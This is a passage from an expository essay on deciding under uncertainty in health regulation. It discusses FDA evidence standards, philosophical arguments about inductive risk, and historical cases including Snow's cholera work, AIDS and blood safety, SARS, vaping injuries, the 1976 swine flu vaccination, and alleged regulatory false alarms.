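A precaution can also prevent the study, because if nobody handles the solvent, the investigators have no exposed workers to follow. The managers could instead give the substitute to half of the workers, chosen at random. This gains 8.80 on average, more than waiting does, and turns the first year into a randomised trial.

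### What US drug law requires

American law sets different standards of evidence for different decisions about the same drug. The statute is in the U.S. Code (2020), and the labeling rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017).

| Decision | Standard |
|---|---|
| Begin testing on people | The company submits its safety data and may start after 30 days, unless the FDA finds an unreasonable risk |
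| Approve for sale | Adequate tests must show that the drug is safe, and there must be substantial evidence that it works |
| Add a warning to the label | Reasonable evidence of a causal association |
| Tell certain patients never to take it | A known hazard, not a theoretical possibility |
| Suspend approval immediately | An imminent hazard to public health |

The FDA must refuse to approve a new drug for sale if tests show that it is unsafe, if they fail to show that it is safe, or if the agency has too little information to decide. Refusing when in doubt makes sense partly because the company controls the evidence. If the FDA approved drugs when in doubt, the company would have little reason to run a trial that might go badly.

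The company must also add a warning as soon as there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes a significant harm. Under the regulation, "a causal relationship need not have been definitely established". When there are no data from patients, serious poisoning in animals can justify a warning in a black-bordered box, the most prominent kind. Neither the warning standard nor the legal definition of substantial evidence requires anyone to know how the drug works.

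The standards follow Hill's gradation fairly well. A warning leaves the drug available to anyone who still wants it, so it needs less evidence than telling a group of patients never to take it. But a glossary published by INHN, a network for the history of psychiatric drugs, says that to its writers' knowledge no regulator has ever defined or quantified "reasonable evidence". The wording can greatly change how much evidence is needed. According to *Causality Assessment in Premarketing Drug Clinical Trials*, the FDA advised companies in 1997 to report serious, unexpected reactions during trials whenever they could not rule out a causal link. This was an extremely low standard, since hardly anyone can rule out a link from a single case. In its final rules of 2010, the agency asked instead for evidence suggesting that the drug was the cause.

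The FDA is revising what it means by substantial evidence of effectiveness. Companies generally used to need two good trials, although the law has allowed one trial with confirmatory evidence since 1997. A draft from June 2026 makes the single trial the normal route, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). Evidence about a mechanism can help confirm the result, as Prasad and Makary had also said in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026).

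Under the draft, the strictness of the statistical test should depend on how likely the drug was to work before the trial. Suppose a trial detects 90% of effective drugs and wrongly passes 2.5% of ineffective ones, the usual limit. If half of the drugs tested are effective, fewer than 3% of those that pass will be ineffective. If only one in twenty is effective, about a third of those that pass will be ineffective, so the same trial result deserves much less confidence. A well-understood mechanism can make up for somewhat weaker statistics, but it does not replace the trial.

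### Whether the cost of a mistake belongs in the science

Hill wanted scientists to judge the evidence separately from its consequences, but the philosopher Richard Rudner had argued the opposite in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want far better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

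Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and leave the decision to people who know the consequences. The threshold formula fits this arrangement, since epidemiologists can estimate p while somebody else works out C/H. Rudner had foreseen this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the claim that it is 10%, and so must have decided that the evidence for that claim was good enough.

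Heather Douglas developed the argument in 2000 by examining choices scientists make during a study. Pathologists looking at liver slides from rats given dioxin had to decide whether borderline cases were tumours. Counting them as tumours makes false alarms more likely, and not counting them makes missing a real hazard more likely. This affects the published figure, but people who use the figure can't easily see the choice or undo it.

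This weakens Hill's separation but does not destroy it. In the 1950 smoking study, no reasonable choice about borderline cases could have hidden a difference between 2 non-smokers and 27. When an association is weak, such choices can decide the result, and the best remedy is for scientists to publish the estimate under each choice. Under its draft, the FDA will openly consider how serious a disease is and whether patients have other treatments when it decides whether one trial is enough.

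Phillips and Goodman give a practical reason for using probabilities. If regulators act only on "proven" hazards, researchers and manufacturers have a lot to gain by nudging a result just above or below the threshold for statistical significance. Phillips and Goodman think this temptation would disappear if regulators could ban an easily replaced chemical on an even chance that it was dangerous, but it would probably move to the new threshold, because somebody would still profit from pushing the estimate across it. The threshold people argued about would at least reflect the consequences of acting or not acting.

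### When the probability is a guess

Nobody can look up the chance that an unstudied solvent is harmful, so the 10% figure is a judgement. Phillips and Goodman themselves cite research showing that experts, like everyone else, have poor intuition about quantities.

A poor estimate often does no damage, because the decision depends only on whether the estimate is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 5%, investigators who estimate 8% and 50% should both support a switch that the managers can easily reverse. If the estimates range from 1% to 30%, they fall on both sides of the threshold, and the disagreement is a good reason to pay for the study.

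The difficulty is much worse when the possible harm is enormous. If a hazard could do a million times as much damage as the precaution costs, the threshold for acting is a probability of one in a million. The decision then depends on whether the chance is one in a million or one in a billion, which nobody can tell by judgement. Anyone can justify almost any precaution by choosing a small probability that is still above the threshold, or dismiss it by choosing a smaller one. Hill ended his lecture with Robert Browning's line that the world may end tonight, and remarked that most people still get ready to catch the 8.30 the next day. They are right whatever the probability, because staying at home would not save the world. However likely a danger is, the case for a precaution needs some account of the harm it would avert.

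### The risks of precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precaution cannot be a general principle, because there are risks on every side. A strict approval process protects patients from dangerous drugs but also delays their access to useful ones, sometimes for years. A rule against doing anything that might cause serious harm would forbid both approving a new drug and delaying it. Sunstein thinks such a rule seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Phillips and Goodman similarly object that restricting everything until someone proves it harmless is also a decision based on ignorance.

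These are good objections to a blanket rule, but the action threshold can account for them if C includes the dangers of the precaution. Suppose the substitute solvent has a 2% chance of being as harmful as the original might be. Switching then cuts the chance of harm from p to 2% rather than zero, so the threshold rises from 5% to 7%. If nobody has studied the substitute, it may well be more dangerous than the original. Sunstein himself allows stricter precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

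People easily overlook such downsides, as a recent warning about paracetamol (acetaminophen, or Tylenol, in the US) shows. In September 2025 President Trump told pregnant women not to take the drug. The FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, wrote to doctors that evidence suggested a possible association with autism and ADHD in children, but noted that scientists still disagreed. Straight Arrow News' *How Trump’s warnings shifted ER Tylenol prescriptions for pregnant women* reports that three weeks later emergency rooms were prescribing the drug to pregnant women 20% less often. The rate took about 11 weeks to recover. It did not change among other women, so the warnings probably caused the drop, though the researchers could not prove this or tell whether doctors or patients had become more cautious.

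A letter to doctors costs almost nothing to send, but C should also include the pain and fever of women who went without the drug. Paracetamol is the medicine doctors recommend first for these symptoms in pregnancy, according to the obstetrician Asma Khalil, who led a review of 43 studies described in HealthDay's *No Link Between Acetaminophen and Autism, ADHD, Evidence Review Concludes* (2026). In the review's sibling comparisons, which covered nearly 263,000 children, those exposed in the womb were no more likely to be autistic. 24.hu's *Másfélmillió fős kutatás cáfolta meg Donald Trumpot* (2026) reports that a Danish study of more than 1.5 million children then found no added risk of autism at any dose or stage of pregnancy. In June, *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again* (Cunningham, 2026) reported the same result from another sibling study. The hazard is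 therefore much less likely to be real than it seemed when earlier studies prompted the warning.

The warning's effects may be hard to reverse, even though prescriptions recovered. HealthDay's *TikTok Flooded With Misinformation After FDA Linked Painkiller With Autism* (2026) describes a study of 53 videos posted soon after the announcement. Misleading videos received more than half of all the views, and one of them reached 10.3 million. The researchers began the study because pregnant patients in their own clinics were asking whether the drug was safe. A regulator can withdraw a letter in a day, but the fear it caused may last much longer, and any estimate of how hard the measure is to undo should include that fear.

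## Choosing measures in an outbreak of unknown cause

In an outbreak, health officials may have to choose a measure before anyone knows the cause, while new cases arrive every day. On the morning of 2 August 1976, a nurse at a veterans' hospital in Philadelphia telephoned CDC about two patients with severe respiratory illness, one of whom had died. Both had attended an American Legion convention in the city in late July. By that evening officials knew of 18 deaths, mostly from pneumonia, among people who had been at the convention, and 71 other cases. At first, investigators knew where the victims had been but not what had made them ill. They later discovered the bacterium responsible, *Legionella pneumophila*.

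Goodman, Buehler and Mott, in *Defining Field Epidemiology*, use this outbreak to explain how field epidemiology differs from planned research. Epidemiologists in the field have to ask whether they know enough to act and, if not, take first steps that they can change later. Even a one-day delay can cause trouble. During an *E. coli* outbreak at Crater Lake National Park in Oregon in 1975, officials put off control measures for a day to get better data, and then faced a congressional hearing and accusations of a cover-up.

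### Finding what the cases share

CDC's *Investigating an Outbreak* lists control measures as the eleventh of thirteen steps. In practice, officials usually start them as soon as they know the source of an illness and how it spreads, which they can often learn without identifying the agent.

Investigators first need a case definition, a fixed set of criteria for deciding who counts as having the illness. It combines symptoms or simple test results with limits on time, place and type of person. CDC warns against including the suspected cause in the definition. Suppose that 200 people work in each wing of a building, and that 18 in the west wing and 6 in the east wing fall ill, so the west wing looks three times as dangerous. If the investigators had counted only people from the west wing as cases, they could not have made this comparison. They would also have missed the six patients in the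 east wing, who might have shown that the cause lay elsewhere.

A loose case definition finds more of the people affected, which helps in the early search for clues, while a tight one keeps unrelated illnesses out of the comparison that tests a theory. In 1989, doctors began seeing patients with severe muscle pain and a very high count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. Officials first counted anyone who had at least 2,000 of these cells per cubic millimetre and no other known cause for the high count. They later lowered the limit to 1,000 but required muscle pain bad enough to interfere with daily life. In a CDC exercise with seven patients, four meet each definition, but the second drops a patient with a high count and milder pain and adds one with a count of 1,670 and severe pain.

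Investigators then look for an exposure that is more common among the cases, often using a case-control study. In the 1989 outbreak this was L-tryptophan, a dietary supplement. CDC recounts that the supplement came off the market before anyone suspected a particular agent in it. Investigators eventually traced the illness to a contaminant that had appeared when one factory changed its production process. The withdrawal removed the dangerous tablets, though it probably removed harmless ones from other factories too.

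### Cholera in London

In 1854 most British health officials believed that cholera came from foul air given off by rotting waste. John Snow believed that people caught it by swallowing something from the bodies of earlier patients, usually in their drinking water. The two theories were hard to test against each other because poor districts tended to have both bad smells and bad water.

Snow compared London districts with different water supplies. The Lambeth Company had moved its intake up the Thames to Thames Ditton, beyond the reach of London's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall Company still drew its water at Battersea. In *Communication of cholera by Thames water*, Snow pointed out that districts with Lambeth water had suffered less in the epidemic that began in 1853, but not in 1849, before the intake moved. Any lasting difference between the districts, such as poverty or low ground,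 should have affected both epidemics.

Snow then compared individual houses. In much of south London the two companies' pipes ran down the same streets, so next-door neighbours could have different suppliers, and many did not know which company they used. In the opening weeks of the epidemic, the death rate was 14 times as high in houses with Southwark and Vauxhall water as in houses supplied by the other company. By the reasoning Cornfield later applied to smoking, foul air could explain this only if it was more than 14 times as common in the Southwark and Vauxhall houses, which was unlikely because neighbours breathe much the same air.

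Snow's more famous investigation was of an outbreak around Broad Street in Soho, which killed about 600 people, most of them in early September. Most of the dead had lived near one public pump, and the exceptions helped his case. A widow in Hampstead, miles away, died after drinking water delivered from the pump. No workers died at a brewery close to the pump, where they drank beer and water from the brewery's own well. On 7 September Snow presented his findings to the parish authorities, who had the pump handle removed the next day.

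By then the number of new cases had fallen sharply, partly because many residents had fled. Snow wrote that he could not tell whether the well was still dangerous when the handle came off. A local clergyman, Henry Whitehead, later traced the contamination to a sick baby in the house next to the pump, whose mother had emptied the water from its nappies into a leaking cesspool beside the well. The baby's father fell ill on the day the parish removed the handle, so the removal may still have prevented a second wave.

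Snow's map of the deaths, which popular accounts often credit with persuading the parish, came later. He first showed it to the Epidemiological Society of London on 4 December and published it in January 1855 in the second edition of *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera*.

A committee of the government's General Board of Health reviewed the Soho outbreak in 1855 and rejected Snow's explanation that contaminated water spread cholera. The mistaken belief that foul air caused the disease led to both harmful and helpful measures. In the late 1840s it led officials to flush cesspools and sewers into the Thames, from which many Londoners drank. After the river's stench became unbearable in 1858, the same belief led Parliament to pay for large new sewers that carried the waste downstream. These kept sewage out of the drinking water and helped to end cholera in London.

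The Italian anatomist Filippo Pacini described the cholera bacterium in the year of the Soho outbreak, but hardly anyone noticed, and Koch's work came thirty years later.

### AIDS and the blood supply

CDC first reported the illness later called AIDS in June 1981. By March 1983 it had received reports of more than 1,200 cases and 450 deaths. According to CDC's *Current Trends Prevention of Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)*, most patients were gay men with many partners, people who injected drugs, or recent immigrants from Haiti. Eleven had haemophilia, a bleeding disorder they treated by injecting clotting proteins made from other people's plasma. An infant had also developed a severe immune deficiency after receiving platelets from a man who was later found to have AIDS. The cause was still unknown, but the pattern closely resembled hepatitis B, which spreads through sex and blood.

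A December 1982 report on the infant's case warned that if the platelets had carried the agent, a donor could pass it on before feeling ill, and the illness might take a long time to appear (quoted in Katz, 2005, *The HIV experience*). Blood banks could not protect patients just by turning away donors who looked sick.

CDC scientists proposed two measures at a meeting of more than 200 people in Atlanta on 4 January 1983. Blood banks could ask male donors whether they had ever had sex with a man, and they could test donations for an antibody to hepatitis B. Most people with AIDS had the antibody, so CDC predicted that the test would catch 90% of donors who had the disease, although it did not detect AIDS itself. One plasma company, Alpha Therapeutics, had been excluding donors in the risk groups since 17 December. Volunteer blood banks and gay organisations objected that Alpha's questions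 invaded donors' privacy, and the meeting ended without agreement.

Nine days later, the main blood bank organisations advised their members to ask donors about early symptoms of AIDS and contact with patients, but called questions about sexual preference inappropriate. Katz lists scientific uncertainty and distrust of the CDC among the reasons officials settled on asking donors to exclude themselves.

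On 4 March 1983 the US Public Health Service, which included CDC, issued recommendations introduced with the words "Although the cause of AIDS remains unknown". It advised members of the risk groups to stop giving blood and plasma until a laboratory test became available. The Service acknowledged that this would exclude many people at little risk, because nobody could tell which members of a group were dangerous. It did not ask blood banks to question donors about sex or to use the hepatitis test.

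In 1983 French scientists isolated the virus now called HIV, and in 1984 American scientists provided convincing evidence that it caused AIDS. A blood test followed in March 1985. The virus infected more than half of the 16,000 Americans with haemophilia and over 12,000 people who had received transfusions.

The March advice was right about how AIDS spread. Its worst mistake was to treat every recent Haitian immigrant as a risk, although CDC admitted knowing very little about why some Haitians had AIDS. It also relied on people in the listed groups not to donate blood, but some infected people had no reason to think they belonged to one.

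### What the Institute of Medicine concluded

The US government later asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent health advisory body, to examine these decisions. The institute's report, *HIV and the Blood Supply* (1995), concludes that officials consistently chose the least aggressive option they could justify. The committee behind the report thought it would have been reasonable to require both the questions about sex and the hepatitis test in January 1983.

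The committee acknowledged that its verdict had the benefit of hindsight. Nobody had shown that the hepatitis test would work, and even in 1995 the committee could say only that either measure would probably have prevented some infections. But its argument did not depend on knowing about HIV, since everything the committee cited in favour of the two measures was available at the January meeting.

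The committee also criticised how blood bank officials had estimated the risk. The officials put the chance of transmitting AIDS at one per million transfusions, and kept to that figure throughout 1983 as the evidence against it grew. The Institute of Medicine thought they had chosen a figure low enough to justify doing nothing more. Americans received about 20 million units of blood and blood components a year by the 1990s. At one infection per million units, it would have taken 600 years to infect 12,000 people. The officials had little idea how many people carried the infection without symptoms, which helps to explain the error but not why they never changed the figure.

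The danger was much greater for people with haemophilia because manufacturers made each batch of clotting concentrate from the plasma of 1,000 to 20,000 or more donors. If one donor in 10,000 carried the virus, a batch from 20,000 donors would have had an 86% chance of including at least one infected donation. Each bag of cryoprecipitate, an older and less convenient treatment, came from a single donor, so someone who used 500 bags in a year would have had about a 5% chance of receiving an infected one. Even if only one donor in a million carried the virus, about one in fifty concentrate batches from 20,000 donors would have been contaminated.

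CancerNetwork's *Securing International Blood Supply Against HIV* reports that on 13 January 1983 Jane Desforges, an editor at the *New England Journal of Medicine*, urged a return to cryoprecipitate. Doctors and patients were reluctant because the concentrate had transformed the treatment of haemophilia in the 1970s. The committee thought doctors and patients gave too much weight to the concentrate's proven benefits and too little to a danger that was still uncertain.

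The manufacturers also argued against automatically recalling every batch that contained plasma from a donor suspected of having AIDS. In July 1983 they told the FDA's advisers that three or four such donors could lead to the recall of the country's entire supply. If true, this was a serious objection, since people with haemophilia can bleed to death. But the FDA could not check the claim, and industry representatives were prominent among its advisers.

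Another missed opportunity concerned hepatitis, which doctors had long known the concentrate carried. The committee judged that manufacturers might have developed, before 1980, a way of heating the concentrate to kill viruses. Heating also kills HIV, so this measure against hepatitis would have protected many people from HIV before anyone knew it existed.

The committee recommended that officials decide in advance what evidence would trigger which response. It said blood banks should stop taking blood from any group of donors that epidemiologists identify as high risk, and that worries about stigma should affect how they do this, not whether. It also said they should use a partly effective test that carries little risk, unless something better is about to replace it. Some triggers would only require officials to study their options. *Blood Safety Changes Ordered* (Shaw, 1995) reports that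 in October 1995 the US health secretary appointed a director of blood safety, which the committee had also recommended.

### SARS

In February 2003 a doctor from southern China, where an unexplained pneumonia was spreading, infected other guests at a Hong Kong hotel. They carried the illness to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. The World Health Organization issued a global alert on 12 March and soon named the illness severe acute respiratory syndrome, or SARS.

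Early in the 2003 SARS outbreak, investigators knew that patients had a high fever and trouble breathing, and that many new patients were hospital staff who had treated earlier ones, but laboratories had not yet found the cause. Chinese scientists had suspected the bacterium *Chlamydia*, and in mid-March other laboratories suspected a paramyxovirus, a relative of the measles and mumps viruses. By then hospitals were isolating patients and protecting staff with masks and gowns, and health officials were tracing patients' contacts and monitoring them for ten days. Laboratories reported a new coronavirus in late March, and the World Health Organization confirmed it as the cause in April.

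The control measures hardly changed after that, because they would have been much the same for any microbe that spread between people at close range. In July the World Health Organization declared the outbreak contained. SARS had infected about 8,000 people and killed nearly 800.

Success also depended on the fact that people with SARS rarely infect others before they fall ill, which nobody knew in March 2003. Suppose that each patient would otherwise infect three others, and that hospitals isolate every patient perfectly from the first symptom. If 10% of infections happen before symptoms appear, each patient infects 0.3 others and the outbreak dies out, but if half do, each patient infects 1.5 others and it keeps growing. Isolating the sick could not have stopped HIV, which people can pass on for years while feeling well.

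The first case definition for SARS was fairly narrow, as the one for AIDS had been. It required symptoms and either contact with another case or a visit to an affected area. This is close to the mistake CDC warns against. It did little harm in tracing contacts, but it made patients with no known link easy to miss. Toronto relaxed its precautions in May, thinking the outbreak was over, and then discovered that SARS had been spreading unnoticed among hospital patients. The focus on close contact also gave no warning of an outbreak in a Hong Kong housing estate, where more than 300 people fell ill and faulty drains probably spread the virus between flats. Many airports checked travellers for fever and found almost no cases.

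### The vaping injuries

In the summer of 2019, American hospitals began admitting young, previously healthy people with severe lung damage. All of them had recently vaped, and none had an infection that could explain the damage. The link to vaping was strong partly because doctors had made recent vaping part of the case definition, so comparing patients with other people could not test the link. Investigators could still compare what different patients had vaped.

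In early September CDC advised people to consider not using any e-cigarettes while the investigation continued. Massachusetts temporarily banned the sale of all vaping products. But most patients said they had vaped THC, the main psychoactive ingredient of cannabis, often in cartridges from informal dealers, and CDC increasingly focused its warnings on those products.

In November CDC reported finding vitamin E acetate, an oil that some sellers used to thicken THC liquid, in lung fluid from all 29 patients it had tested. A larger study then found the oil in 48 of 51 patients and in none of 99 healthy people. By February 2020 the outbreak had caused about 2,800 hospitalisations or deaths, including 68 deaths. CDC considered vitamin E acetate strongly linked to the outbreak, but said it did not have enough evidence to rule out other ingredients.

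In January 2020 CDC dropped its general advice against vaping and kept the warning about THC products. The general advice had covered the right products, but it also applied to people who had quit cigarettes by switching to nicotine e-cigarettes. CDC told them not to go back to smoking, though some may have concluded that cigarettes were safer.

### Measures that can survive a wrong theory

Each of these measures depended on some assumptions about the illness but not on others.

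| Measure | What had to be true | What could remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the pump handle | The well water made people ill | Whether it contained a microbe or a poison |
| Excluding blood donors | The donors' blood carried the cause, and officials had picked the right groups | Which microbe it was |
| Isolating SARS patients | Patients spread the illness, mostly after they fell ill | Which microbe it was |
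| Warning against all vaping | Something in the vapour damaged the lungs | Which ingredient it was |

The measures could work even though the agent was unknown because they blocked its route to people. They would have failed if officials had been wrong about that route. If cholera had spread through the air, closing the pump would not have protected the people of Soho. The evidence about the route therefore had to be good, and in the cholera and AIDS cases it came from comparing who fell ill, as Hill's viewpoints require.

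A broad measure works under more theories, but usually imposes a larger burden. Suppose officials investigating the vaping injuries had estimated a 50% chance that THC liquid was the cause, 20% for nicotine liquid, 20% for the devices and 10% for something unrelated to vaping. Suppose also that stopping the injuries was worth 100 units, and that the burden was 5 units for a warning about THC products and 30 for a warning about all vaping. The THC warning would produce an average net benefit of 45 units (50 minus 5), and the general warning 60 (90 minus 30). If later evidence raised the chance for THC liquid to 90% and left 8% for nicotine liquid and devices combined, the THC warning would produce 85 units and the general one only 68.

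With those figures, the best policy is to start with a broad measure and then narrow it, as CDC roughly did in 2019. This works only if officials do narrow the measure, and the easier a precaution is to undo, the less harm a mistaken first guess does. The 1983 donor advice stated that it was temporary and that a laboratory test would replace it.

A measure that only reduces a risk can also be worth taking. The Institute of Medicine thought that officials in 1983 had passed over partial measures because they wanted to remove the risk completely. If the hepatitis test had caught even half of the infected donors, it would have prevented many infections in the two years before an HIV test became available.

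Officials can learn from measures that differ from place to place if someone compares the results. In 1983 some American blood collectors asked donors about their sexual behavior and others did not, but the Institute of Medicine found that officials missed the chance to learn from these local efforts. Snow had learned about cholera from such a difference when one water company moved its intake and the other did not.

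### Childhood hepatitis in 2022

Sometimes investigators cannot find a route to block. In April 2022 the World Health Organization reported a cluster of severe hepatitis (liver inflammation) among young children in the UK. By 8 July it knew of 1,010 probable cases in 35 countries, and at least 38 children had needed a liver transplant. The children tested negative for the usual hepatitis viruses. Many had an adenovirus, which became the first main suspected cause, although adenoviruses rarely damage the livers of healthy children.

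Attention then moved to adeno-associated virus 2 (AAV-2), which usually cannot multiply unless another virus is present, and SARS-CoV-2, the cause of COVID-19. An estimated half of the children in England had caught SARS-CoV-2 between December 2021 and April 2022.

Gurdasani, Trent and colleagues (2024), in *Acute hepatitis of unknown aetiology in children*, scored each suspected virus from 0 to 3 on each of Hill's nine viewpoints. SARS-CoV-2 got 20 points out of 27, AAV-2 got 16 and the adenovirus got 11. They concluded that the adenovirus alone was unlikely to be the cause, but that neither SARS-CoV-2 nor AAV-2 had been proven to be the cause. They suspect that the hepatitis was a delayed reaction to infection, possibly involving both viruses in genetically susceptible children.

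The scores look more exact than they are. They count analogy as heavily as timing, a weakness of such scoring in general. Part of the evidence on timing was that visits to English emergency departments for liver conditions in children aged one to four rose about 16 weeks after COVID-19 infections did. But there were only about 30 more of these visits than expected in the first half of 2022, and the researchers had tried ten delays and several models. They could not test AAV-2 this way because nobody routinely monitors it.

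If Gurdasani and colleagues are right, a measure aimed at the adenovirus in April 2022 would probably have targeted the wrong virus. A broader measure was hard to find because the children had no meal, product or place in common and all the suspected viruses were already widespread. Cases peaked in late April and then declined while the cause was still unknown.

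## What false alarms and late responses have cost

John Snow is famous for correctly linking cholera to contaminated water. Doctors who raise the alarm about something harmless seldom get into the textbooks, so anyone who learns only from the famous cases will tend to overrate early warnings. To judge how readily people should act on a warning, it helps to know how much harm has come from acting against hazards that weren't real and from acting too late against those that were.

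### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published case studies in which people had ignored early warnings of a real hazard. The editors had also asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but received no suitable ones. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner looked for such examples in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed people from universities, companies, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Four authors or pairs of authors, most of them critics of regulation, supplied the majority.

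In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if regulators had imposed some measure, such as a ban or a warning label, and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk was absent. Only four of the 88 cases qualified. The paper lists how they classified each one.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
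| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Besides the saccharin label, the false alarms were the 1976 swine flu vaccination, the FDA's long reluctance to allow irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize to guard against a blight that did much less damage than expected.

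The definition excludes some cases that most people would call false alarms. Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug, is among the 11 that nobody regulated, because its manufacturer withdrew it under pressure from lawsuits. Pregnant women still lost the drug. The 11 also include the fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which led some British parents to leave their children unvaccinated, and the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure many women.

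Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that Hansen and Tickner's team labelled highly uncertain risks as real, sometimes by treating a disputed association as a proven cause or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a measured value. Such criteria could lead to a false alarm being classified as a "real risk" without anyone noticing. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but remain confident that few of the alleged false alarms really were false alarms.

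The share of false alarms depends more on the 32 unsettled cases than on how any single case is labeled. Without the unsettled cases, there are 28 real risks and 4 false alarms, so one in eight is a false alarm. If half of the 32 eventually proved harmless, and regulators had acted on all of them, the share would rise to 20 out of 64, or nearly a third.

These figures don't show how often precautions are mistaken, because the team started from complaints rather than from a list of all precautions or a random sample of them. Critics had reason to pick their best examples, so false alarms are probably over-represented among the 88. But a mistaken ban can also prevent the research that would expose it, since researchers have little reason to study a product that nobody can buy, and the mistake may never reach a critic's book. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The review does show that many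 people who complain of false alarms have chosen poor examples.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with failures to act, but they compare two selected sets of cases and have no count of failures. They also suggest that regulators can correct a false alarm quickly. That was true of the swine flu alarm, which was over within a year, but less true of food irradiation. The FDA withdrew its permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and did not approve irradiated spices until 1983. The saccharin label lasted for over twenty years, until an understanding of how the rat tumours arose led to its removal.

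### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

Early in 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of an influenza virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests showed that it had spread among more than 200 recruits. No one under 50 had antibodies to it, and every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. Vaccine makers also had to decide quickly, because they grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, which would have stopped production for months.

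On 10 March the government's vaccine advisers recommended immunising the population. David Sencer, the director of CDC, sent the proposal to his superiors, arguing that the government could tolerate needless spending better than needless deaths. President Ford announced the programme on 24 March. Congress provided about $135 million.

There were signs that the danger was smaller than officials feared. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. Monkeys also became only mildly ill. By December no swine flu had appeared outside Fort Dix, and doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Officials stopped the programme on 16 December. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that they had vaccinated about 45 million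 people in ten weeks.

Investigators later found 1,098 patients whose Guillain-Barré syndrome had begun between October and January. Of these, 532 had recently been vaccinated, although only about a fifth of the population had been. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* puts the extra risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations. That is up to 450 extra cases among the 45 million people vaccinated. Since 3 to 5% of patients die, the vaccine may have caused 14 to 22 deaths.

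A National Academies committee concluded that the evidence favoured a causal link between the 1976 influenza vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome in adults, but that the evidence for any mechanism was weak at most. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* gives a relative risk of 7.6 for the 1976 vaccine and still calls the mechanism unsettled. Officials had started the vaccinations as a precaution against a pandemic that never came, and they stopped them because of a real hazard whose mechanism was unknown.

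The government also paid $83 million to people who sued it. The programme cost CDC some of its reputation, and Sencer lost his job.

The decision to vaccinate could have been reasonable even though swine flu did not return. The 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans. Suppose a swine flu pandemic would have killed as many, and vaccination would have prevented half of those deaths. Vaccinating all 200 million Americans would have caused about 2,000 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome and 60 to 100 deaths. Counting only deaths, the programme was worth it if the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.6%. Hansen and Tickner themselves doubt that the decision was wrong, even in hindsight.

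The better objection is that officials could have made the vaccine and stored it until swine flu reappeared, as one of the vaccine advisers suggested. A dissenter whose words the National Academies reprinted also thought it prudent to produce the vaccine but not necessarily to give it. Supporters of immediate vaccination replied that people would fall ill and die while the doses were on their way. In 1957, doctors had used only about a quarter of the vaccine before the main outbreaks.

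If waiting would have meant losing a quarter of the lives that vaccination could save, storing the vaccine would have led to about 4,000 extra deaths in a pandemic and none otherwise. Vaccinating everyone at once would have caused 60 to 100 deaths either way. The expected number of deaths is the same under both plans when the chance of a pandemic is about 2%. Decision-makers needed to estimate that chance and revise it as the months passed without another case.

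No official would estimate the chance of a pandemic. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their study for the US health secretary, describe how Sencer and his superior took pride in refusing to do so. Ford was told only that a pandemic was possible, so he had no reason to change course in the summer. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that making the vaccine and giving it should have been separate decisions, with vaccination triggered by a second outbreak of a stated size. Sceptical state officials told them that their states could have planned and finished the vaccinations within two months of such an outbreak.

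Neustadt and Fineberg doubted that doctors would ever agree to state probabilities. As the next best thing, they recommended asking what evidence would lead to a change of course, and what the new course would be. Russell Alexander, one of the vaccine advisers, had in effect asked Sencer this.

### A true signal and a costly withdrawal

In 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. A few babies in the trials had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it, but too few for the difference to be statistically significant. The package insert listed it as a possible reaction, and regulators watched for it. Within a year they had 15 reports, and officials suspended vaccination in July 1999. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, a national case-control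 study then confirmed an increased risk, beginning three days after vaccination. In October CDC's advisers withdrew their recommendation and the manufacturer took the vaccine off the market.

The RotaShield rotavirus vaccine did increase the risk of intussusception. MIT Technology Review reports that early analysis suggested one extra case in every 2,500 vaccinated children, but about a year later the best estimate was one in 10,000. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* gives one or two in 10,000.

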